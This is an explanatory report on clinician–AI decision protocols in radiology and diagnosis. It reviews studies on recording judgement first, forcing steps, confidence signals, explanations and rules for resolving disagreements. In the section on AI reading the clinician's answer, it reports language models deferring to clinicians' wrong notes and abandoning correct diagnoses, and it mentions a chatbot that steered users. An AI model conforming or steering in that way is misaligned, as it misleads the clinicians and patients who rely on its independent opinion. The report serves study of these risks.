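The radiologists who answered first went from 25% to 40%, although they made nearly all of their decisions before they saw a triangle. Most of their 15-point increase must therefore come from differences between the images. That leaves about 13 points as the effect of the triangle itself. The effect was small for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these findings, the radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% if they answered first.

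Answering first weakened the AI's influence, but the radiologists then held on to their own answers. They changed only 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. This was costly, because the AI was right more often than they were. For findings on which experts rarely disagree, their accuracy was:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI output from the start | 96% | 62% |
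| Own answer first | 94% | 66% |

Recording an answer before seeing the AI output improved accuracy when the AI was wrong and reduced it when the AI was right. Because the AI was usually right, accuracy across all findings was almost the same, at 91% when the AI output was shown from the start and 90% when answers were recorded first. The study was too small to establish differences of this size. Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found that a similar step made lay people less likely to accept wrong AI advice, but a department also needs to know how the step affects acceptance of correct advice.

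Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step did not slow the radiologists down. But those who answered first found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others. The gap could be due to chance, though it is plausible that people have little use for advice they receive when they think they have finished.

### A trial with doctors and written cases

Everett and colleagues tested the effect of the order of opinions on 70 US doctors (39 residents and 31 senior physicians), nearly all in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which were written summaries of real patients' histories, examinations and laboratory results. The doctors did not have to question a patient or decide which facts to collect, which is a large part of diagnosis in practice. The researchers had kept the vignettes unpublished so that they could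 not be in the AI's training data.

For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group had the customised GPT-4's opinion from the start. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary reference sources such as PubMed and UpToDate, then gave the AI the case and their answers.

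The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%. No separate group worked without AI throughout. The 75% is the AI-second group's score on their first answers, so the seven-point gain is the same doctors' improvement on the same cases after using AI. Some of that gain could come from taking a second look. The doctors also knew they would get another attempt, which may have made them less careful the first time.

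The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The researchers had planned for 225 cases, which would give a better than 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. A large advantage for AI second is therefore unlikely in this setting, but the trial can't distinguish between no difference and a moderate advantage for AI first. Its power was probably lower than planned, because the calculation treated cases as independent and one doctor's cases tend to resemble each other.

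The order made a clearer difference to the final diagnosis and next steps, which would decide a real patient's care. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these items (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), while the groups were within half a point of each other on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The final diagnosis and next steps account for only four of the 19 marks, so the advantage largely disappears in the total. The higher score on these items was one of several secondary outcomes, and Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as a source of hypotheses. Still, the direction of the difference is the opposite of what supporters of the rule would expect.

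Recording first answers revealed harm that would otherwise have been missed. After doctors in the AI-second group read the AI's opinion, their scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of the total). In 11 of those 12, the score fell by one point out of four. The AI may have misled the AI-first group just as often, but those doctors had not recorded earlier answers to compare.

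The AI-first group took an average of 631 seconds per case and the AI-second group 688, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the AI-second average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. Excluding people after randomisation can bias a comparison, but the larger difference is probably closer to the time the rule adds when doctors follow it properly, about a minute and a half on a ten-minute case.

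### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

An AI that reads the doctor's answer before giving its own can become anchored too. Everett's system had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written. In a sample of 58 cases from two of the vignettes, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when it had not seen the doctor's answers and 48% of the time when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

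The doctors in the AI-second group were therefore getting a second opinion that partly repeated their own, which could help explain why they did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. It also makes agreement less reassuring, because doctors will naturally take a matching diagnosis as independent support when it is partly based on their own.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's notes affect the diagnoses that language models list. They gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with simulated clinician's notes. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed it less often than when they worked from the case alone, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero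 for Gemini 3 Pro. Expert notes raised the rate by an average of 20.4 points, but those notes contained the correct diagnosis, so some of the gain came from copying.

For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues advise getting the AI's answer before the clinician shares any reasoning. A hospital can follow this advice and still have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the answer. The software can send the case to the model without the clinician's entry and hide the result until the entry is locked, so that neither opinion can influence the other.

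If the AI must be given the clinician's notes, including a warning helps. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, the three models they tested this on correctly made the diagnoses they had missed because of misleading notes. Expert notes still improved the models' diagnoses.

Discussing the case with the AI afterwards can undo this independence. In the simulations, GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so in only 6% to 7% of cases, but when it was wrong, it accepted the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. A model's switch to the clinician's diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the clinician was right, and the protocol should preserve the model's original answer as well as the clinician's.

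### Wrong advice before and after reading a mammogram

Everett's trial measured overall performance without planting errors in the AI's advice. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan planted such errors in a 2026 study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 stored mammography examinations in three rounds at least a month apart: unaided, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps highlighting the areas behind its recommendation. The researchers made 30% of the AI's recommendations wrong but believable by shifting them one category on a scale like BI-RADS.

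For some cases, the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, and the researchers counted how often they followed it when it was wrong. For others, the radiologists read the case first, and the researchers counted how often they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

| | AI only | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown before their own decision | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
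| Gave up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Reading first made almost no difference. Without heatmaps, the two rates differ by four readings out of 180, which chance could easily explain. The comparison may also make the rule look more effective than it is. Some of the radiologists' first answers were presumably wrong, so the share of *correct* first answers that they gave up was probably higher than 33.9%. The AI-first figure may also include radiologists who would have chosen the same wrong category without the AI.

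This is very different from the veterinary radiologists' reluctance to change their answers. A likely reason is that neighbouring categories on a mammography scale differ only in degree, so a small change may feel like a refinement, whereas saying that a finding is present after all means admitting a miss. If so, recording one's own judgement first should work better for yes-or-no questions than for scores, though none of these studies tested this directly.

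The heatmaps roughly halved both rates, a far larger effect than the order had. However, the heatmap round came last, when the radiologists had already read the cases twice. Without heatmaps, the two most experienced radiologists gave up a correct answer in 28.3% of these cases and the two least experienced in 38.3%, but with two people in each group the difference could easily reflect individual habits. Half of the examinations showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use would be, so the results don't show how often such errors would happen in screening.

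AuntMinnieEurope's account suggests that a safer workflow may require radiologists to record an unaided first reading, but the results give little reason to think that this would stop them from following wrong advice.

Revisions did more good than harm in a study with a more realistic error rate, *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025). Inexperienced residents diagnosed fractures on real patients' X-rays, first without AI and then with it. After seeing the AI output, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. They missed an average of 100 fractures with AI, compared with 129 without it. No group saw the AI output from the start, so the study supports adding AI after a first reading but does not show that this order is best.

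### Second-reader and concurrent use in lung CT

In radiology, recording one's own judgement first usually takes the form of second-reader use, in which the radiologist makes a full search without AI and then sees the AI output, which can add anything they missed. Its advantage should be greatest in search tasks such as finding lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers. With concurrent reading, the radiologist may search the unmarked areas less carefully, as mammography readers appeared to do in the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues.

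Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, reviewed 17 studies of lung nodules on CT scans. Two of the studies directly compared second-reader use, where radiologists read the scan before seeing the AI output, with concurrent use, where they see the output from the start. Sensitivity was about two percentage points higher with second-reader use, which would mean finding about 20 more of every 1,000 nodules.

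The extra sensitivity takes time. Compared with unaided reading, second-reader use lengthened reporting by 11% to 26%, while concurrent reading shortened it by 11% to 30%. These ranges come from different studies with different software, so the gap between them is only approximate. Ewals and colleagues consider concurrent reading much more feasible because radiologists' schedules are full. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, reports that experienced radiologists regard the second reading as a "time-thief" because they have to sort through false alarms and nodules of doubtful importance.

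All of this evidence is old by the standards of AI software. Ewals and colleagues covered studies published between 2017 and 2022. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024) searched up to March 2023 for studies of lung cancer screening and excluded older software that did not use deep learning. Only one of the 11 included studies tested both modes.

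In that study, Hsu and colleagues asked three residents and three experienced chest radiologists to read 150 scans. They read each scan unaided and then looked at the AI output. Eight weeks later, they read the same scans concurrently, with the AI output available from the start. Concurrent reading always came last, so any memory of the scans would have improved its results. Geppert and colleagues judged all 11 studies to be at high risk of bias. Better AI could also weaken the case for reading unaided first, because if the software misses very few nodules, a careful unaided search adds less but takes just as long.

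The newer comparisons by Pesapane and Everett can't confirm or overturn the two-point advantage in lung CT, because they tested different tasks, neither of which required people to search hundreds of image slices for something small.

### Keeping the first reader away from the AI

Own judgement first still asks the person who gave the first answer to judge whether it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues compared this with other ways of combining a clinician and an AI:

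- Traditional: the clinician sees the AI output along with the case.
- Inhibition: the clinician answers, sees the AI output and then gives a final answer. This is own judgement first.
- Displacement: the clinician answers and never sees the AI output. If the AI disagrees, another clinician who knows about neither answer reads the case, and the majority wins.
- Replacement: the AI decides alone.

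They tried these on four kinds of case. Fourteen radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on 18 X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees watched up to 90 short endoscopy videos. The figures show the share of correct answers.

| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
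|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| Replacement | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Traditional | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Inhibition | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

In both comparisons, clinicians did better when they saw the AI output first than when they recorded their own judgement first. In the MRI study, the same radiologists used each order on half of the scans, so differences in skill can't explain the seven-point gap. The 16-point gap in the ECG study is harder to interpret because different people used each order. If people who are right 54% of the time alone work with an AI that is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they would reach only about 86% even if they settled every disagreement correctly. The group that saw the AI output first scored 82%, which is suspiciously close to that limit,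 so its members may simply have been better at reading ECGs.

A formula from Cabitza and colleagues, slightly rearranged, helps to explain why own judgement first did so poorly on the MRI scans. Let *H* be the clinician's accuracy alone, *A* the AI's accuracy, and *r* the share of disagreements that end with the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, if the clinician's and the AI's errors are independent, then:

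final accuracy = *H* × *A* + *r* × [*H* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *H*) × *A*]

The first term is the share of cases in which both are right. The bracketed part is the share in which they disagree, so exactly one is right. For the MRI scans, *H* was 0.76 and *A* was 0.80, so both would be right in about 61% of cases and they would disagree in about 34%. To reach 77% accuracy, the radiologists must have settled only about 47% of the disagreements correctly. If they had followed the AI in every disagreement, they would have settled 56% correctly and matched its 80% accuracy.

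The same formula applies to displacement, except that a new reader settles the disagreement. A new reader is right about as often as any clinician working alone, so *r* equals *H*, or 76%. The predicted accuracy is then 0.61 + 0.76 × 0.34, or 87%, which matches the result in the table. On this calculation, displacement did better because the person settling the disagreement had no earlier answer to defend.

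The same reasoning explains the exceptions. A new reader of the ECGs would be right only 54% of the time, so calling one in was little better than chance. The orthopaedists who read the spine X-rays settled about 78% of disagreements correctly by themselves, so bringing in a colleague added almost nothing. They are the only group that did better than the AI alone by recording their own judgement first. A department considering the rule should therefore run a pilot that records first and final answers, to find out how well its own clinicians settle disagreements.

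The evidence for displacement has an important weakness, because Cabitza and colleagues only simulated it, drawing a second participant's answer at random from those they had already collected. In a real department, the second reader might guess that any case sent to them was in dispute. Displacement also needs more staff. In the MRI study, clinician and AI agreed on 68% of cases, so it would require about 1.3 full readings per case. Recording one's own judgement first requires two decisions per case, but the same person makes both, and the second is often a brief check.

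### When to require a first entry

Recording one's own judgement first has the best support in search tasks, where the main danger is that the clinician stops looking and there is time for a full unaided reading. Lung CT is the clearest example, though the advantage is small and the studies are old. This approach also makes sense when clinicians are good at resolving disagreements between their own judgement and the AI output, as the orthopaedists were.

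The case for trainees is different because it concerns learning. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft recommends the rule for them, and the European Society of Thoracic Imaging warns that radiologists with weak basic training may struggle to challenge wrong AI predictions. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiments measured accuracy over a few sessions, so they don't show whether recording a judgement first preserves skills over several years.

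The evidence is against recording a judgement first when the AI is clearly more accurate than the clinician and the clinician rarely changes an answer, because the first entry then preserves more wrong answers than right ones. Weaker evidence also counts against it for final diagnoses and next steps with a language model, at least when the model reads the doctor's answer before giving its own. In an emergency, even a delay of a minute and a half may be too long.

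A hospital that shows AI output from the start can still require clinicians to record their own judgement first in a random sample of cases, perhaps one in 20. Once it has established the correct answers, it can use these cases to measure how often clinicians abandon a correct judgement after seeing the AI output and how often they reject correct advice. A department might also want these first entries for legal reasons, because mock jurors judged a missed bleed less harshly when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI output. However, sampling would not provide that protection for cases outside the sample.

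## Checklists, prompts and warning signals

Recording an answer before seeing the AI output is one form of cognitive forcing, a built-in step that makes a person think before accepting advice. A protocol can also add steps between the output and the decision, or limit what the output shows. Nearly all the evidence on these measures comes from test cases, and much of it from people with no medical training.

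In the head CT case, five devices might work like this:

| Device | What it asks of the clinician | Head CT example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic checklist or time-out | Stop and go through a fixed list of questions | Check the flagged area for motion blur, calcification and tumour |
| Required alternative diagnosis | Name another explanation and the evidence for it | Write down what else could have produced the bright patch |
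| Forced delay | Wait before seeing or accepting the advice | Study the scan for 30 seconds while the result stays hidden |
| Case-specific warning | Look harder at the cases marked as doubtful | See a red signal because the AI is often wrong on blurred scans |
| Withholding | Decide without the AI where it is likely to mislead | Read the blurred scan unaided |

Checklists, prompts to consider alternatives, and delays take effort on every case. Warnings and withholding the AI's advice can be limited to a few cases, but someone has to work out beforehand where the AI goes wrong. The trigger also matters, because a checklist that opens only when the AI flags a scan won't open for a bleed that the AI missed.

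### Forcing steps before AI

Doctors used cognitive forcing before they had AI advice to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes two ways to reduce diagnostic errors caused by biased thinking. Educational strategies teach clinicians about biases in advance, for example in lectures or simulations. Cognitive forcing acts at the moment of decision, through a checklist or a diagnostic time-out.

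Forcing steps are based on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions with fast mental shortcuts and seldom switch to slow analysis because it takes effort. A doctor who knows all about anchoring can still fall into it at the end of a night shift. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing steps improved diagnostic accuracy more than education did, though they don't say by how much.

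Researchers testing a checklist need cases in which the first impression is likely to be wrong. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, used online cases designed to induce bias in their randomised trial, with the diagnostic error rate as the main outcome. Error rates on such cases don't apply to a ward, where most first impressions are right and a checklist can prevent fewer errors. The trial also didn't involve AI, and clinicians may find it harder to resist a wrong answer on a screen than to question their own hunch.

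### Three forcing steps and a plate of food

Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Because clinicians are expensive to recruit, the researchers chose a task that lay people could do. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the high-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing a harmless one.

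The experiment had six conditions:

- No AI: the person worked alone.
- Explanation: the suggestion appeared at once, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour.
- Uncertainty: the same display also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if the person clicked for it.
- Update: the person answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
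- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

On demand, update and wait were the forcing designs. The results below are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

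Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong. But people who had no AI did far better on the same meals, so forcing recovered only a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives a hospital no basis for choosing between a delay, a click and a first answer.

Forcing also left overall accuracy unchanged, apparently because it helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when the AI was right. It raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, people who saw right advice at once must have chosen correctly about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% with forcing. At these rates, forcing would break even with an AI that is wrong 21% of the time and lower accuracy by nearly four points with one that is wrong only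 5% of the time. The five-point loss is an indirect estimate and could be due to chance, so a department should calculate its own figure. Still, it is a reason not to force extra thought on every case when the software is very accurate.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. The evidence that people disliked these designs is mainly correlational. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong, which could happen under any design because trusting people check less.

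Forcing helped some people more than others. The researchers measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. A complete answer named both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI's advice about a meal was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the complete answer from 2% to 11% among people who scored high in need for cognition. Among people who scored low, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved on the easier choice of what to remove.

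### When thinking harder does not help

Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing steps in an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), the steps failed to reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

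One possible reason is that thinking longer helps people catch an error only if they have something to check the AI's answer against. The meal photographs showed the bread or rice that the AI had missed, so anyone who paused could find it. People can't check in the same way whether an agitated patient will become violent, and another minute of thought may just give them more reasons to accept the AI's answer.

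A change in wording did work in an earlier study of a similar problem. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave only a descriptive flag, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

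This was a web experiment with test cases. If clinicians can easily ignore a wrong flag, they may ignore a correct one just as easily. Less directive advice did not protect the physicians in the sepsis experiment, so a hospital can't assume that softer wording is safer.

### Choosing the question

A protocol that requires an alternative diagnosis leaves the clinician to find and assess it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a related criticism of cognitive forcing in general, that the software still explains only its own recommendation and gives people little help in judging the other options.

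Software could supply an alternative diagnosis. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, designed an experiment in which medical students and clinicians see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, and have to choose between them. In one version a single system presents both, and in the other two systems argue against each other. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the design. All participants work through ordinary single-recommendation cases first, so improvement from practice could be mistaken for a benefit of seeing two diagnoses.

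Experiments outside medicine give some guidance on what prompts should ask. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before they judged its draft. Asking them to identify the assumptions behind the plan reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, and there was no sign that asking both questions was better than asking about assumptions alone. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a department that chooses its prompts by staff survey could choose the less effective one.

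In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. Without a warning, they followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. Requiring a written response may therefore create extra work without giving more protection.

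For the head CT, these results suggest that one specific question, such as "What might the AI have mistaken for blood?", would work better than a general request to reflect. No one has shown that this works with radiologists.

### A traffic light on the AI's advice

A warning that varies from case to case can spare clinicians extra effort when the advice looks sound. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning in a randomised trial with 72 physicians. The same team, based in Pakistan, had shown in an earlier trial that doctors trained to use AI follow errors planted in its advice. According to the newer trial's registration, participants needed at least ten hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output.

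Each physician worked through six written cases in a session of about 75 minutes. They could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case, but the researchers had prepared these in advance, so nobody could question the model. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

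- An accuracy figure at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's score on standard medical benchmarks, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- A rating and a traffic light beside each recommendation showed how much confidence three language models had in it, on average.

Under the registered rules, the light was red if the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%. It was green only at 100%, which required complete confidence from all three models.

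Reviewers blinded to group assignment scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed recommendations had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the cues might recover about half of such a loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The score depends heavily on the final diagnosis. The scoring plan, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces from the trial registry, gives 18 points for the best final diagnosis and one for each plausible candidate diagnosis or correct finding. The score also combines cases with sound and flawed recommendations. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it would be about 15 points on those cases. The cues also helped physicians accept good advice if some of the gain came from cases with sound recommendations.

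One group saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, and the other saw neither, so the trial can't show which cue worked. Separating their effects would take two more groups, each shown only one cue. Even then the cues would overlap, because the accuracy figure sets the point at which the light turns red.

It is also unclear whether the physicians thought harder. A red light is a further opinion on the case, so a physician could have scored better by distrusting every red recommendation, without any extra reasoning. That would be fine for patients as long as the light is accurate.

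### When the checking models share an error

The light is least useful when the models that produce it make the same mistake as the model they are checking. The three models in the registration were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which was also the model being checked. They come from different companies but may have been trained on much of the same medical text.

Suppose that each of three checking models misses 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss the same one only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same errors, this rises to 20%. If half of the errors each model misses are common to all three, it is about 10%. Adding a fourth or fifth model would barely reduce that, because the common errors would remain.

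Averaging can also hide one model's low confidence. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85% and two models are 95% confident in a wrong recommendation. If the third model is 60% confident, the average is 83% and the light turns red, but if it is 70% confident, the average is 87% and the light stays orange. Showing the lowest rating beside the average would reveal the disagreement but cause more false alarms.

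The trial probably made the checkers' task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so the checking models were reviewing mistakes they had not made. When ChatGPT makes its own error, perhaps because a rare disease looks like a common one, the other models may make the same mistake and fail to flag it. The physician then sees apparent agreement among several systems and has less reason to doubt the answer than with no light. A hospital that uses such a signal should record the colour with each case and count how many wrong recommendations had an orange or green light.

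### Accuracy on similar past cases

A reliability signal can come from the AI's record instead of from other models. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Decisions improved when participants were shown how well the AI had done on earlier cases resembling the current one, but not when they were told its overall accuracy.

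The study appears to be the one in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which has a matching design and some of the same authors. Participants saw a list of an individual's attributes and the AI's prediction about that individual. One group learned at the start that the AI was 80% accurate and what this meant. Another group saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. Another saw the AI's accuracy for similar individuals alongside its overall accuracy of 80%.

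Gurney and colleagues apply the result to physicians, but in their abstract they describe the 272 people only as participants, so the result should not count as evidence about doctors. They also chose the cases so that, for half of the AI's wrong predictions, the displayed confidence or accuracy was below 80%, a sign that the prediction might be wrong. A signal in a real hospital might give a useful warning less often.

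The signal helped most when the AI was wrong but confident. This makes sense because a confidence score comes from the same model that made the mistake, whereas accuracy on similar cases comes from checked results. Confidence scores can still work if they are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of outputs scored at 80% confidence are right. In an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues, well-calibrated scores raised accuracy by 20% among 184 people solving logic puzzles.

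If information about overall accuracy doesn't help physicians either, the traffic light probably produced most of the gain in the nudge trial. But general warnings can sometimes help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with a biased AI, and warnings about AI error made them less likely to adopt its bias.

A hospital that wants to show accuracy on similar cases needs a store of past cases with confirmed answers and a definition of "similar". For the head CT, this might mean scans with motion blur from patients over 70. Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer cases. If the AI was right on 12 of 20 such scans, its accuracy is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The screen should show both counts as well as the percentage. The department would also have to restart the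 count after a software update.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation of an AI's advice helps only if the reader can use it to spot a bad answer. Many products provide explanations, and buyers often treat them as a safeguard. A *Nature Medicine* study from August 2026 tested explanations using images of skin lesions. Lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed the lesions with an AI's answer alone, with a written explanation from a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions.

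DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the other formats did. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered their accuracy by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the answer alone. Lay people also often became more confident in the wrong diagnosis. If these figures are percentage points, the AI would have to be right about 61% of the time for the gains from explanations to offset the losses.

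The physicians resisted explanations that did not fit their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the answer alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, which is useful in a protocol that tells doctors to seek help when they are unsure. The study's warning is therefore strong for patients who use chatbots but much weaker for doctors.

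*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its prediction. People first decided alone, then saw the prediction, then the explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy and the explanation did not improve it further, though their confidence rose. The experiment was small, with about 27 participants (inferred from its test statistics).

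Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance on AI when they are easy to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations had this effect only if verifying the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This could explain why heatmaps did so well in Pesapane's mammography study. A heatmap points to a spot the radiologist can examine in seconds, while a paragraph about a lesion's "irregular border" requires the reader to know what counts as irregular. A protocol could ask vendors for explanations that point to something in the image or the record, and ask the clinician to look at it before accepting the advice.

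### Withholding the output

If the AI is likely to mislead clinicians on a certain kind of case, the software can hide its answer. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Radiologists in the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues did worse when the AI gave an intermediate probability, so a department might hide those results and show only the very low ones.

A more general rule is to show the advice only where the AI's accuracy on similar cases is above the clinician's break-even point. For readers as hard to mislead as those in the radiography study, an AI that is right on only half of the blurred scans would still be worth showing. The right choice can also differ between clinicians in the same department. If Dratsch's mammography readers were right 70% of the time without AI, an AI that is right on 75% of a certain kind of case would help the very experienced readers and harm the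 inexperienced ones, so a department like that could reasonably show the output to consultants and hide it from trainees.

When a department withholds the AI's result, readers may assume that an unmarked image is negative. The screen should therefore display a notice that the result has been withheld.

The software should also store the hidden results. Once the true diagnoses are known, the department can compare them with the hidden results and with the decisions clinicians made alone. If the hidden results were usually right, the threshold is too strict.

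## What to do when clinician and AI disagree

A clinician may still disagree with the AI after making every check, so a protocol needs a rule for who decides. Breast screening has the most developed rules. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram and already had procedures for resolving disagreements between them, so researchers could add AI to the existing system and follow real patients.

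There are five main rules:

- The clinician decides alone. The AI output is advice, and the clinician's final answer stands.
- Either positive triggers review. If the clinician or the AI flags a case, other clinicians look at it. In breast screening this is usually a consensus discussion between two radiologists.
- A further reader arbitrates. Only the cases on which clinician and AI disagree go to another reader, whose answer is final.
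- The AI prevails in a defined range. Its answer stands when its score is very low or very high, and clinicians decide everything in between.
- The case is escalated. The patient has another test, or a more senior clinician takes over.

### The rules applied to 1,000 mammograms

Suppose that 1,000 women attend screening and ten of them have cancer. One radiologist and the AI read every mammogram independently. The radiologist catches seven cancers (70% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 40 of the 990 healthy women (96% specificity). The AI catches eight cancers (80%) and wrongly flags 55 healthy women (94%). Their answers overlap like this:

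| | Both flag | Only the radiologist flags | Only the AI flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No cancer | 10 | 30 | 45 | 905 |

The results also depend on the review that follows. Suppose the clinician and the AI disagree about three women with cancer and 75 healthy women, and reviewers recall two of the three and 15 of the 75 for more tests. A consensus discussion also covers the cases that both the clinician and the AI flagged. It recalls all six women with cancer and clears five of the ten healthy women.

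For the defined range, suppose the AI clears the 600 lowest-scoring mammograms and recalls the ten women with the highest scores. None of the 600 women cleared has cancer, but the radiologist would have flagged ten of them. Five of the ten women recalled have cancer, and the radiologist would have missed one of them. The other five are healthy, and the radiologist would have cleared three of them.

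| Rule | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled | Readings by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist decides alone, never changing an answer | 3 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Either positive triggers a consensus discussion | 2 | 20 | 1,188 |
| A further reader arbitrates disagreements | 2 | 25 | 1,078 |
| AI prevails at both ends, radiologist decides the rest | 2 | 33 | 390 |
| Escalation: every disagreement leads to a recall | 1 | 85 | 1,000 |

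The table counts each consensus discussion as two readings, though it probably takes longer. Two radiologists working without AI would need 2,000 readings before any discussion. Escalating every disagreement misses the fewest cancers but recalls more than twice as many healthy women as the radiologist alone.

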